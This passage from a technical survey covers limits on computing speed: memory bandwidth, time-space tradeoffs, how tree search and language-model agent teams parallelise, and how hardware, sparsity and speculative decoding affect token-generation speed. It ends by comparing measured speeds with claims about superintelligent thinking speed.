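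Geometry explains part of the gap. Markov notes that the perimeter or surface of a chip limits its external connections, while its capacity grows with area or volume. A flat chip twice as wide has room for four times as many processors but only twice as many connections along its edges. This is enough for matrix multiplication, because the chip also has four times as much fast memory, which halves the traffic per operation. Tasks that reuse data less, such as checking for duplicates, are increasingly limited by the connections as chips grow.

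Memory makers have continued to increase bandwidth. HBM4, the generation of high-bandwidth memory introduced in 2026, offers up to 2,048 gigabytes per second per stack, compared with 1,254 for the previous generation and 128 for the first in 2013. The latest increase came from doubling the number of connections, while the maximum speed of each fell from 9.8 to 8 gigabits per second. Ma and Patterson report that the cost of high-bandwidth memory, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The capacity of a single DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years.

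These trends especially affect language models, because a model has to read from memory for every token it writes, so bandwidth limits how many it can write per second. Ma and Patterson argue that designers should concentrate on memory and on faster connections between chips rather than on more arithmetic. Some of their proposals would also suit search programs. High-bandwidth flash, for example, would store 512 gigabytes in a stack as fast as HBM4. It wears out with repeated writing and reads 4,096 bytes at a time, so it could hold a fixed table of heuristic estimates but would be a poor place for a constantly changing list of visited states.

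Another option is to put processors next to the memory, which would give an estimated two to five times as much bandwidth per watt. Putting them on the memory chips themselves would give an estimated five to ten times as much, but the program would have to split its data into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Exhaustive search splits easily, but a search that checks for duplicates doesn't, because a new state may match one stored in any of the pieces. Processors stacked with memory may also have to run more slowly to stay cool.

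### Trading memory for time

A long computation can be done with far fewer bits of memory than it has steps, even if it can't be divided into small independent branches. A machine that takes t steps can write only about t bits, so t bits of memory are always enough. In 1975 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant reduced this to about t/log t. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about √(t log t) is enough for any computation on a multitape Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes on several tapes. For 10^24 steps, ignoring constant factors, Williams's bound is 9 × 10^12 bits, or 1.1 terabytes, compared with 10^24 bits for the original bound of t.

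Williams divides a t-step computation into blocks of b steps. Within a block, the machine can reach only a small stretch of each tape, so the block's result depends on the results of a fixed number of earlier blocks. Tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree with up to about t/b levels, in which each result takes about b bits. Evaluating the tree depth-first in the ordinary way requires storing results at every level, or about t bits in total, so it saves no memory.

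A method Cook and Mertz published in 2024 uses the same memory at every level, even while that memory holds other data. Suppose two memory cells hold 5 and 7, which the machine will need later, and it must compute the product of two new values, x and y. It can add x to the first cell, add y to the second, then subtract x from the first, multiplying the contents of the two cells at the start and after each step. If x is 2 and y is 3, the four products are 5 × 7, 7 × 7, 7 × 10 and 5 × 10. Adding the first and third and subtracting the other two gives 35 + 70 − 49 − 50 = 6, which is xy. Subtracting y from the second cell then restores the original 5 and 7, and neither x nor y needed its own cell.

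This approach needs about b + (t/b) log b bits of memory for the whole tree. Larger blocks increase the first term because each result is longer, while smaller blocks increase the second because the tree is taller. The two terms are about equal when b is √(t log t), which gives the theorem.

Saving memory this way takes an enormous amount of time. In the example, the machine has to compute x and y twice each, once to add them and once to subtract them. This repetition multiplies at every level of the tree, and the functions that Williams needs are much harder to evaluate than a product. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026) note in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* that the running time is 2^O(√(t log t)). If we again ignore constant factors, a computation of a million steps, which takes a millisecond at a nanosecond per step, would need about 4,500 bits instead of a million,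 but the number of steps would have more than 1,300 digits.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the time to 2^O(√t) and the ordinary memory to about √t. Their method also borrows memory that already holds other data, then restores that data afterwards. But the method may need to borrow far more than t bits, so it isn't a practical remedy either. For the exhaustive search of 10^24 nodes, depth-first search already needs only 2,400 bits and hardly any extra time.

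The theorem also does not cover every kind of computer. It relies on each tape head moving only a short distance in b steps, while an ordinary computer can jump to any address in its memory. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, lists such random-access machines among the open cases. Henzinger and colleagues report a later OpenAI manuscript with a method that would simulate t steps on such a machine in about t^(4/5) memory. For randomised and quantum machines, Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) gives a bound of t/√(log t), which saves only about a factor of nine at 10^24 steps. That result relies on Anthropic's unrefereed preprint about the exponential time hypothesis, and Ben Daniel knows of no person who has checked all its proofs.

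Williams's theorem implies that some problems solvable with s bits of memory need almost s^2 steps on a multitape machine. Reducing the memory for t steps to t^ε for every ε above zero would prove that P and PSPACE are different, and therefore that STRIPS planning, which is PSPACE-complete, has no polynomial-time method. Williams expects an obvious approach, applying the theorem again within each block, to be difficult. The method of Cook and Mertz needs the values of an algebraic extension of each block's function as well as the block's result, and nobody knows how to compute those values in little memory.

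## How well search divides among many processors

An exhaustive search divides among a billion processors with almost no loss of efficiency, because no branch depends on what another contains. Better methods save work by using early results to decide what to examine next, which makes them harder to divide. A search program therefore often has to balance doing less work against using more processors.

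### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Suppose a program takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are spent on steps that must run one after another. With 100 processors, the other 95 hours shrink to 57 minutes, but the 5 hours remain. The program now takes just under 6 hours, a speedup of 16.8. A thousand processors give a speedup of 19.6, and no number of processors can give more than 20.

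The part of a computation that must run serially limits how much extra processors can speed it up. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If s processors can share a fraction p of the work, the speedup is at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which approaches 1/(1 − p) as s grows. The law hardly affects the search of 10^24 nodes, because its longest chain of dependent steps is only about a hundred long, or one part in 10^22 of the work. If 5% of that search had to run serially, it would take at least 1.6 million years on any number of processors.

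John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with larger machines usually give them larger problems. Suppose a program runs for an hour on 100 processors and spends 3 minutes on serial steps. One processor would need those 3 minutes plus 100 times the other 57, or about 95 hours, so the speedup is about 95. Gustafson's law measures how much more work gets done in a fixed time, while Amdahl's measures how much sooner a fixed problem finishes. The two are consistent because the serial steps take up 5% of the hour on the large machine but only 0.05% of the total work.

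Gustafson's reply works when the serial part stays about the same size as the problem grows. In *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, a simulated stock market took about 8 minutes with 50 agents and about 9 minutes with 500, because the program sent its requests to the model in parallel. The serial part of an exhaustive search also grows slowly. With ten options at each step, a tree ten times larger adds only one more choice and three or four more rounds of comparison to the longest chain of dependent steps. But doing 95 times as much work extends that search by only about two levels, and Gustafson's law doesn't help someone who wants the same plan sooner.

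### Alpha-beta pruning on many processors

In the earlier example of alpha-beta pruning, the program can skip two of the opponent's replies to B because it has already calculated that A is worth 5. If two processors start on A and B at the same time, the one working on B doesn't have this value yet, so it examines every reply. *Othello is Solved* (2023) notes that alpha-beta searches the tree sequentially and that naive parallelization doesn't improve it much.

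*Comparative study of performance of parallel Alpha Beta Pruning for different architectures* (2019) bases its program on root splitting, in which each processor takes some of the moves in the current position and searches what follows from them by itself. In a game tree with ten moves per position and 24 levels, serial alpha-beta with perfect move ordering examines 2 × 10^12 positions. The first move accounts for 1.1 × 10^12 of them, because the program must find its exact value. The other nine account for only 10^11 each, because the program just has to show that they are no better. If ten processors take one move each and share no results, each must find an exact value and so examines 1.1 × 10^12 positions. Together they examine 5.5 times as many positions as a single processor would, so the search runs only 1.8 times as fast.

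The Young Brothers Wait method avoids most of this waste. At each position, the processors finish examining the most promising move before they divide the others, its "younger brothers", among themselves. *On Probabilistic Parallel Programs with Process Creation and Synchronisation* (2010) explains that if the first move doesn't make the rest unnecessary, all of them probably need examining. In the example, using the method only at the top of the tree would give a speedup of less than 1.7, because the first move takes more than half the work. But programs can apply the same rule at every level, so many processors can share the work on the first move too.

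With perfect ordering, the method examines no more positions than the serial search. The processors still have to wait for the first brother at every other level, so the time to rule out a move doubles with every two levels of depth. Over the 24 levels, these waits add up to 8,191 position evaluations in sequence. Dividing the total work by this number gives a theoretical maximum speedup of about 240 million.

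Real programs order moves imperfectly and fall short of this. If the third move in a position would have ruled out the rest, the processors searching the fourth to the tenth do useless work. If they wait for the third move's result, they are idle. According to *Othello is Solved*, Young Brothers Wait and another method, Lazy SMP, are popular on single computers, where all the processors share one memory. Clusters may need different methods, and the best choice depends on the bandwidth and delay between machines.

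### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations from the current position and records the results of each move. In each simulation, the program goes down the tree by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. At the end of the path, it evaluates the new position by playing the game out quickly or by using a neural network. It then adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

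In a serial search, each simulation can use the results of all the earlier ones, but simulations that start together have to choose their paths from the same record, without one another's results. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) points out that the usual selection rules are deterministic, so most simulations will follow similar paths. Sixteen processors may then evaluate nearly the same position sixteen times.

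The usual remedy is a *virtual loss*. When a simulation chooses a move, the program immediately records a loss for that move, then replaces the loss with the true result when the simulation ends. Suppose move A has won 12 of 20 simulations and move B 11 of 19. The first processor chooses A because its average is higher, 60% against 58%. The virtual loss reduces A's record to 12 wins in 21, or 57%, so the second processor chooses B (ignoring the bonus for seldom-tried moves). *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports that most Go programs use virtual losses, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nobody seems to know who invented them, though *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) traces the idea back to a 2008 paper by Chaslot and colleagues.

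A virtual loss spreads simulations out by sending some to moves that a serial search would have ranked lower at that point, so it recovers only part of what the missing results would have provided. *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains* (2020) cites studies suggesting that virtual losses merely exchange time for effectiveness.

Measured speedups depend heavily on whether one counts simulations or measures playing strength. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) defines speedup as the reduction in the time needed for a fixed number of simulations. If simulations take up most of the running time, M processors achieve a speedup close to M by this definition, however useful the simulations are. The paper measures search quality separately.

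*A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) collects several earlier measurements. When each thread (a stream of instructions with a processor core to itself) built its own tree, the number of simulations per second grew in proportion to the number of threads, up to the 16 tested. When the threads shared one tree and used virtual losses, the number grew less than proportionally, mainly because threads had to lock parts of the tree while updating them. A Go program with a shared tree and no locks, running on 4 to 8 threads, beat the same program with separate trees on 64 cores. Sharing results evidently helped more than an eightfold increase in processors. In games against itself, another Go program with a shared tree improved well up to 16 cores, but the improvement dropped off after 22.

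### Inherently serial problems

Some problems appear hard to divide among processors by any method. One is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, since each needs the results of earlier ones, and nobody has found a way to skip most of the steps. Every problem in P can be converted to this one, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for all of them.

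*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning. It calls a problem parallel if it belongs to the class TC, which is the same as NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve in very few rounds (see the section on signal speed). It calls problems outside this class *inherently serial*. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that P contains such problems. The paper hypothesizes that for many important tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, progress requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

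They illustrate the difference with sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a person can fill in many of the squares independently, so nine people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each square depends on others, so extra people would mostly wait. Extra people would therefore speed up a large pile of easy puzzles but not one hard puzzle, even if both took the same total work.

Their argument about decisions concerns a system that acts many times in a row, where each state of the world depends on the previous state and action. They prove that in some constructed examples, choosing even an approximately optimal action is inherently serial. Learning how to act is also hard to parallelize. Many training methods let the system act for a while, add up the rewards and use the total to adjust its behaviour. To find the reward at step 1,000, a simulation normally has to pass through the 999 states before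 it. Running a thousand simulations at once gives a more reliable average but doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

Processors can guess a whole history and check all its steps at once instead of computing them in sequence, but Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the history.

Language models are affected because most of them use a transformer, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. One pass through the network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, however wide the layers are. Chain of thought removes this restriction because the model writes an intermediate result and reads it back in on the next pass, so a longer chain allows more dependent steps. Liu and colleagues point to tests on four sets of mathematics problems, in which longer chains did better than a majority vote among several shorter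 ones that used the same number of tokens in total.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the board game Hex, where playing strength rises with the number of positions that Monte Carlo tree search examines. This shows that more search helps, but many processors can examine positions at the same time. The comparison with majority voting also does not show how well the shorter attempts would have done if a reliable checker, rather than a vote, had picked the answer.

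Liu and colleagues state three limits to their argument. Their results concern the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice. A parallel method may also find an approximate solution that is good enough. For problems outside P, the exponential amount of work matters more than the length of the longest chain. This last limit covers much of search and planning. The tree of 10^24 nodes is only 24 levels deep and is hard to search only because it is so wide. The hypothesis applies more directly to a planner with a good heuristic, which examines few options but must examine them in order.

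### Independent attempts with a checker

Groups of language-model agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) divide a task most easily when each agent attempts all of it alone and a checker picks out a correct result. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as in the earlier case, and all attempts take equally long, ten agents working at once succeed 9.6 times as fast on average as one agent. A hundred agents succeed 63 times as fast, and a thousand almost 100 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 100, the average number of attempts one agent needs, because at least one attempt has to run to its end. This limit is higher when success is rarer, so more agents can usefully share the search.

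Many tasks have no reliable checker. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading agents on a mixture of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Running several attempts in parallel did not consistently improve results, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of recognising the good attempts. Letting a single agent work longer did not reliably help either, and sometimes made results worse.

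When results vary in quality rather than just passing or failing, the returns from extra attempts diminish quickly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it, so the extra 90 attempts add less than one standard deviation. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 12 long tasks, where 50 independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

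A fixed budget also forces a choice between more attempts and longer ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared ways of dividing 100 million tokens among sessions on a problem about packing shapes into a small rectangle. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones.

### Agents that share their work

Cooperating agents can divide a task instead of repeating it, but they have to wait for each other and exchange results. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, of which 18, 10 or 4 were independent and the rest depended on one another. For five agents, the law allows speedups of at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2, respectively. The measured speedups followed the same order and generally stayed below these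 limits.

When the agents received their subtasks in advance, the median speedup over all runs was 1.36. When they had to divide the work among themselves, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. These teams overwrote each other's files and started on functions before the parts they depended on existed. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. Token use grew faster than speed, especially on the most serial tasks, where teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent for an average speedup of 1.13.

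Assigning work in advance helps only if the parts are about equally long. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a main agent to delegate research to other agents, notes that the longest branch determines when the whole task can finish. Adding more agents doesn't shorten that branch.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared success rates in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In one of these tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory,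 although both were available to every agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

The equal budget explains part of this loss, because each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. Having fewer steps hurts performance most on tasks that need a long chain of dependent actions. The worst result, the 70% loss, came from independent agents whose answers the system joined without checking, so it isn't evidence against independent attempts with a checker.

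A team that works well when it is small can also become inefficient as agents are added. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) doubled the number of agents from ten to twenty. With the model DeepSeek-R1, the group completed 82 tasks instead of 84, and its efficiency score fell from 90% to 20%. More capable groups usually completed more tasks in total, but efficiency per agent fell for every model.

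### When sharing helps more than extra attempts

Cooperation works much better when agents can test each other's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and then pass several levels. The agents had no assigned roles and shared a log of what they had tried. The researchers chose an older model because newer ones solve too many of the games to show a difference.

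Three communicating agents solved 4.6% of the games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent ones. For five agents, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. Matching the team of three took 13 independent agents and 3.8 times as many tokens, and matching the team of five took 33 agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from a few games. In one, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. This is possible because the levels build on each other, so one agent's discovery gives the others a better starting point.

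Gunther's bounds still rule out five agents working more than five times as fast as one, since a single agent could in principle do all the work in turn and keep the same notes. The comparison shows how much independent agents lose by repeating each other's work. Communication is also a disadvantage at the start, and independent attempts did better below about 400,000 output tokens per agent. On command-line tasks, where the agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

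Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 100 agents. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and gave the agents 12 hours on nearly every task. Like Gustafson, they fixed the time and measured how much the result improved. The agents worked alone, in teams of ten or, on four tasks, in a single team of up to 100. Team members could post notes on a shared forum. A program scored every submission. The table gives the expected best score on three of the tasks, where higher is better.

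| Task | Agents work | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing formal proofs | alone | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| | in teams of ten | 23.2 | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up an attention layer | alone | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| | in teams of ten | 13.1 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up token generation | alone | 1.77 | 2.12 | 2.36 |
| | in teams of ten | 1.33 | 2.04 | 2.16 |

With 100 agents, ten teams of ten outscored 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. On the last task in the table, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share. A single team of 100 scored 8% to 30% lower than ten teams of ten on all four tasks, and also scored lower than a team of 64 each time. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in a large team copy the leading solution and stop exploring others. But there were only one or two runs with 100 agents per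 task, and the forum's index was too long to show in full, which may have made large teams look worse than they need to.

When scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 0.97 standard deviations lower than the best of a hundred. If team and individual scores have the same spread, ten teams can therefore beat a hundred individual agents when the teams' average score is higher by more than that. In the experiment, the average team was ahead of the average agent by between 0.5 and 4.4 of the agents' standard deviations. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it has to rely entirely on a higher average.

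Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent assigned the work and the others couldn't talk to each other. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than teams without a manager, and even worse than independent agents. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in financial analysis, where a coordinator gave the best results, and so did Mieczkowski and colleagues when they assigned programming subtasks in advance. The difference probably depends on how much is known about the task at the start. A manager can easily hand out a list of separate subtasks, but in an open-ended search the most useful next step depends on what the other agents have just found, and passing those findings through a manager delays them.

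## How fast a single language model can reason

A team of agents can pursue many ideas at once, but each agent still has to write its own chain of reasoning from beginning to end. When a language model reads a question, all the tokens already exist, so it can process them together in a single step, as ACM Queue explains. But it writes by choosing each token based on all the tokens before it, so it can't start on the hundredth until it has chosen the ninety-ninth. The speed of its reasoning therefore depends on how long a machine takes to produce one token.

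### The time one token takes

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They are arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. To produce a token, a chip normally has to read every weight from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each (100 gigabytes), and the chip's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the model to 80 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only about 0.2 milliseconds at 10^15 operations per second, so reading memory takes up nearly all the time.

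Splitting every layer across 100 chips cuts the reading time to 0.125 milliseconds, because each chip reads only a hundredth of the weights. But each chip then holds only part of each result, so the chips must exchange their parts before the next step can start. If the model has 100 layers with two exchanges each, and an exchange takes one microsecond, the exchanges add 0.2 milliseconds per token. Each token then takes 0.325 milliseconds, so the model writes about 3,000 tokens per second. A thousand chips would raise this only to about 4,700, and no number of chips could raise it past 5,000, because the exchanges alone take 0.2 milliseconds.

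Real exchanges also get slower as more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumes that the chips pass their partial results around a ring. With N chips, each exchange involves about √N of them, and the data goes round twice, which takes 2(√N − 1) hops of about a microsecond each. Erdil also counts four exchanges per layer instead of two. If R is the time one chip needs to read all the weights, and D is the number of layers times four times the length of a hop, a token takes

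R/N + 2D(√N − 1).

In the example, R is 12.5 milliseconds and D is 0.4. The first term falls as chips are added and the second rises, so there is a best number of chips even with an unlimited budget. Setting the derivative to zero gives N = (R/D)^(2/3), which is about 10.

| Chips | Tokens per second, two fixed exchanges per layer | Tokens per second, Erdil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
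| 10 | 690 | 340 |
| 100 | 3,100 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 4,700 | 40 |

The last column exaggerates the decline, since a large system would connect its chips in a tree instead of a ring. But the figures near the best number of chips are realistic. For Meta's open Llama 3 models running on H100 chips, the formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second with 8 billion parameters and 234 with 70 billion. The fastest services on NVIDIA hardware in 2024 reached about 400 and 150.

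At the best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to R^(1/3) × D^(2/3). Doubling the memory bandwidth therefore cuts this time by about 20%, while halving the delay cuts it by about 37%. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same paper, notes that one common method takes 30 microseconds to exchange even a single byte on a machine with eight H100s.

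Most of the delay comes from starting the operation and coordinating the chips. The speed of light doesn't require delays this long, because light travels 300 metres in a microsecond and the chips in a rack are at most a metre or two apart.

### Faster memory and faster exchanges

One remedy is to keep the weights in on-chip memory. Erdil cites Groq's chips, which read their on-chip memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the bandwidth of an H100's main memory. Services using them were only two to three times as fast as the best ones on NVIDIA hardware. This is about what the formula predicts if the delays stay the same, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

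On-chip memory is also scarce. Each of those chips held about 230 megabytes, so the 100-gigabyte model would need more than 400 of them. NVIDIA's newer Groq 3 LPX has 256 chips with 128 gigabytes in total. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need eight such systems.

The LPX also shortens the exchanges. Chips usually have to request a transfer, wait for confirmation and compete with other traffic for a link. On the LPX, the chips can skip these steps because a program calculates in advance the clock cycles on which each piece of data will leave and arrive. They also send results in 320-byte pieces, each as soon as it is ready, while the rest of the calculation continues. This only works if the computation's timing is known in advance.

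Cerebras, another chipmaker, avoids many of the exchanges by making one very large chip. The chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, according to a developer's notes on model speeds (Willison, 2026). Taalas, a startup, goes further by building one model's weights into the chip, so running a new model requires a new chip. Its first product stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits.

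### Smaller and sparser models

The simplest way to generate text faster is to use a smaller model. Erdil finds that the maximum speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size is about twice as fast. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, while doubling their width multiplies it by only about 1.6, because chips can share the extra work of a wider layer without exchanging data more often.

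Greater speed usually comes with lower quality. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller, faster version of its programming model that runs on Cerebras chips. Willison asked both versions to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and found the slower one's drawing a lot better.

Storing each weight in fewer bits also reduces the amount of data to read. Erdil estimates that halving the precision of the weights makes a model about 20% to 26% faster, or more if it then fits on a single chip or machine. Lower precision can make the answers worse.

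A *sparse* model divides much of each layer into sections called experts and uses only some of them for each token. If it uses one expert in eight, producing a token for a single user requires reading only an eighth of the expert weights. But providers save money by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. Because different users' tokens need different experts, the machine has to read about two thirds of the experts on average with eight users, and nearly all of them with 32. The provider therefore has to serve very few users at once to keep the full speed advantage.

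Faster output costs more on the same hardware mainly because fewer users share each reading of the model's weights. An H100 can serve about 300 users from one reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Serving more users at once also means exchanging more data, which slows everyone down. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much per token.

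Long chains of reasoning can also slow a model down, because it stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache and has to read that cache again for each new token. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 gigabytes for the weights. Each user needs a separate cache, so with seven users at that length, the machine spends about as much time reading caches as weights. Newer designs compress the cache, and DeepSeek-V3 needs about a sixth as much space per token.

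### Guessing ahead

*Speculative decoding* uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens and the large model to check them. Checking is faster than writing because the guesses already exist, so the large model can process them together, as it does a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. The small model then starts guessing again from there.

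The rule for accepting a guess gives the text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the small model gives the word "bridge" a 50% chance and the large model gives it 30%. When the small model proposes "bridge", the large one accepts it 60% of the time, which brings its frequency down to 30%. The large model always accepts a word if it gives that word a higher probability than the small model does. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the words to which the small model gave too low a probability, each with a chance proportional to its shortfall.

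If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses per round, a round produces (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average. With five guesses and α = 0.8, that is about 3.4 tokens. If the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1, a round lasts 15 milliseconds. That is about 4.5 milliseconds per token, or 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone. Even with unlimited guesses that took no time, a round would produce only five tokens on average at the same α.

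Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models and estimates that the method can about double the speed at the same cost per token. The small model uses extra memory and computing power, and its rejected guesses are wasted. The speedup also depends on how predictable the text is. When the small model can't predict a step in a proof, the large model still has to generate it, so the method saves the least time on the hardest reasoning.

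*Diffusion* language models do not have to write tokens in order. They start with a passage of blank tokens and fill in some of them on each pass, so ten passes may be enough for a whole page. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote 857 tokens per second when Willison tried it in 2025, and Google compared its quality to that of one of its cheapest models. But ten passes can perform only ten passes' worth of dependent steps, however long the page is. If the Serial Scaling Hypothesis of Liu and colleagues is right, hard problems will need more passes, which will remove some of the speed advantage.

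### The fastest measured speeds

Published speeds come from chipmakers, model developers and a few independent testers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on an LPX system in one of NVIDIA's data centres. NVIDIA reports that the median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000. Because models divide text into tokens differently, Artificial Analysis uses the same set of tokens to measure every model's output. NVIDIA's own test on programming questions gave 4,767 tokens per second.

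Larger models are slower. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K2.6 as a trillion parameters. Digital Today reports that Artificial Analysis measured the model at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest service on GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that NVIDIA makes (about 146 tokens per second), and 23 times the speed of the median service (about 43). A year earlier, according to a Cerebras press release, Artificial Analysis had measured Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, at 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras chips and 1,038 on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

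| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Who gave the figure | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas | Taalas | 17,000 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | Artificial Analysis | 3,431 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | Cerebras | Artificial Analysis | 2,522 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | undisclosed | Cerebras | OpenAI | over 1,200 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | Artificial Analysis | 981 |

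Most people use much slower services. NVIDIA says today's most popular agent tools run at about 60 tokens per second. It has published a projection, but no measurement, for a two-trillion-parameter model running on the LPX combined with its GPU systems.

### Delays in training

Training is also partly serial. Each step processes a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights, and the next step needs the adjusted weights. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out how large a model can be trained in three months under this constraint.

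If a model has 100 blocks of layers, with two matrix multiplications per block in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each multiplication has a delay of 9 microseconds, then a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used. About 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can learn from about 9 × 10^15 tokens. That is enough for 4 × 10^14 parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the whole run takes about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations. Moving data between chips would start to waste much of the hardware in far smaller runs, at about 2 × 10^28 operations. That was about 100 times the size of the largest run as of 2024, and about three years away at the rate of growth at the time.

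The upper limit is proportional to the square of the run's length and to the square of the batch size. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and suggests that runs longer than nine months would not be worthwhile. A nine-month run would raise the limit ninefold. The batch size is more uncertain, because beyond some point the model learns little more from a larger batch. Under the most favourable published estimate of how that point grows, the hardware would stay efficient up to 3 × 10^33 operations, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

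### Transistors, neurons and words

Some writers expect machines to think thousands or even billions of times faster than people. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times per second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times per second. It calculates that even if matching one neural spike took a thousand switches in a row, a machine on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It adds that the laws of physics may permit machines to think millions or billions of times faster.

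The calculation uses the time between a neuron's spikes as its unit of comparison. It is meant as a lower bound on what is possible, not a prediction about simulating a brain. It covers the effect of a spike once a neuron has fired, not the computation that decides whether it fires. According to the supplement, nobody knows how many transistors this would take, but it would be surprising if the longest chain of switchings were much longer than a thousand.

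A person who speaks 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, if a token is three quarters of a word. Gemma 4 on the LPX produces tokens about 1,000 times as fast as this person, Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras about 300 times, and a typical agent tool about 18 times. A speedup of 10,000 times would require 33,000 tokens per second, about twice the speed that Taalas claims for a far weaker model. People read faster than they speak, at perhaps 10 tokens per second, so the speedups over reading are about a third as large.

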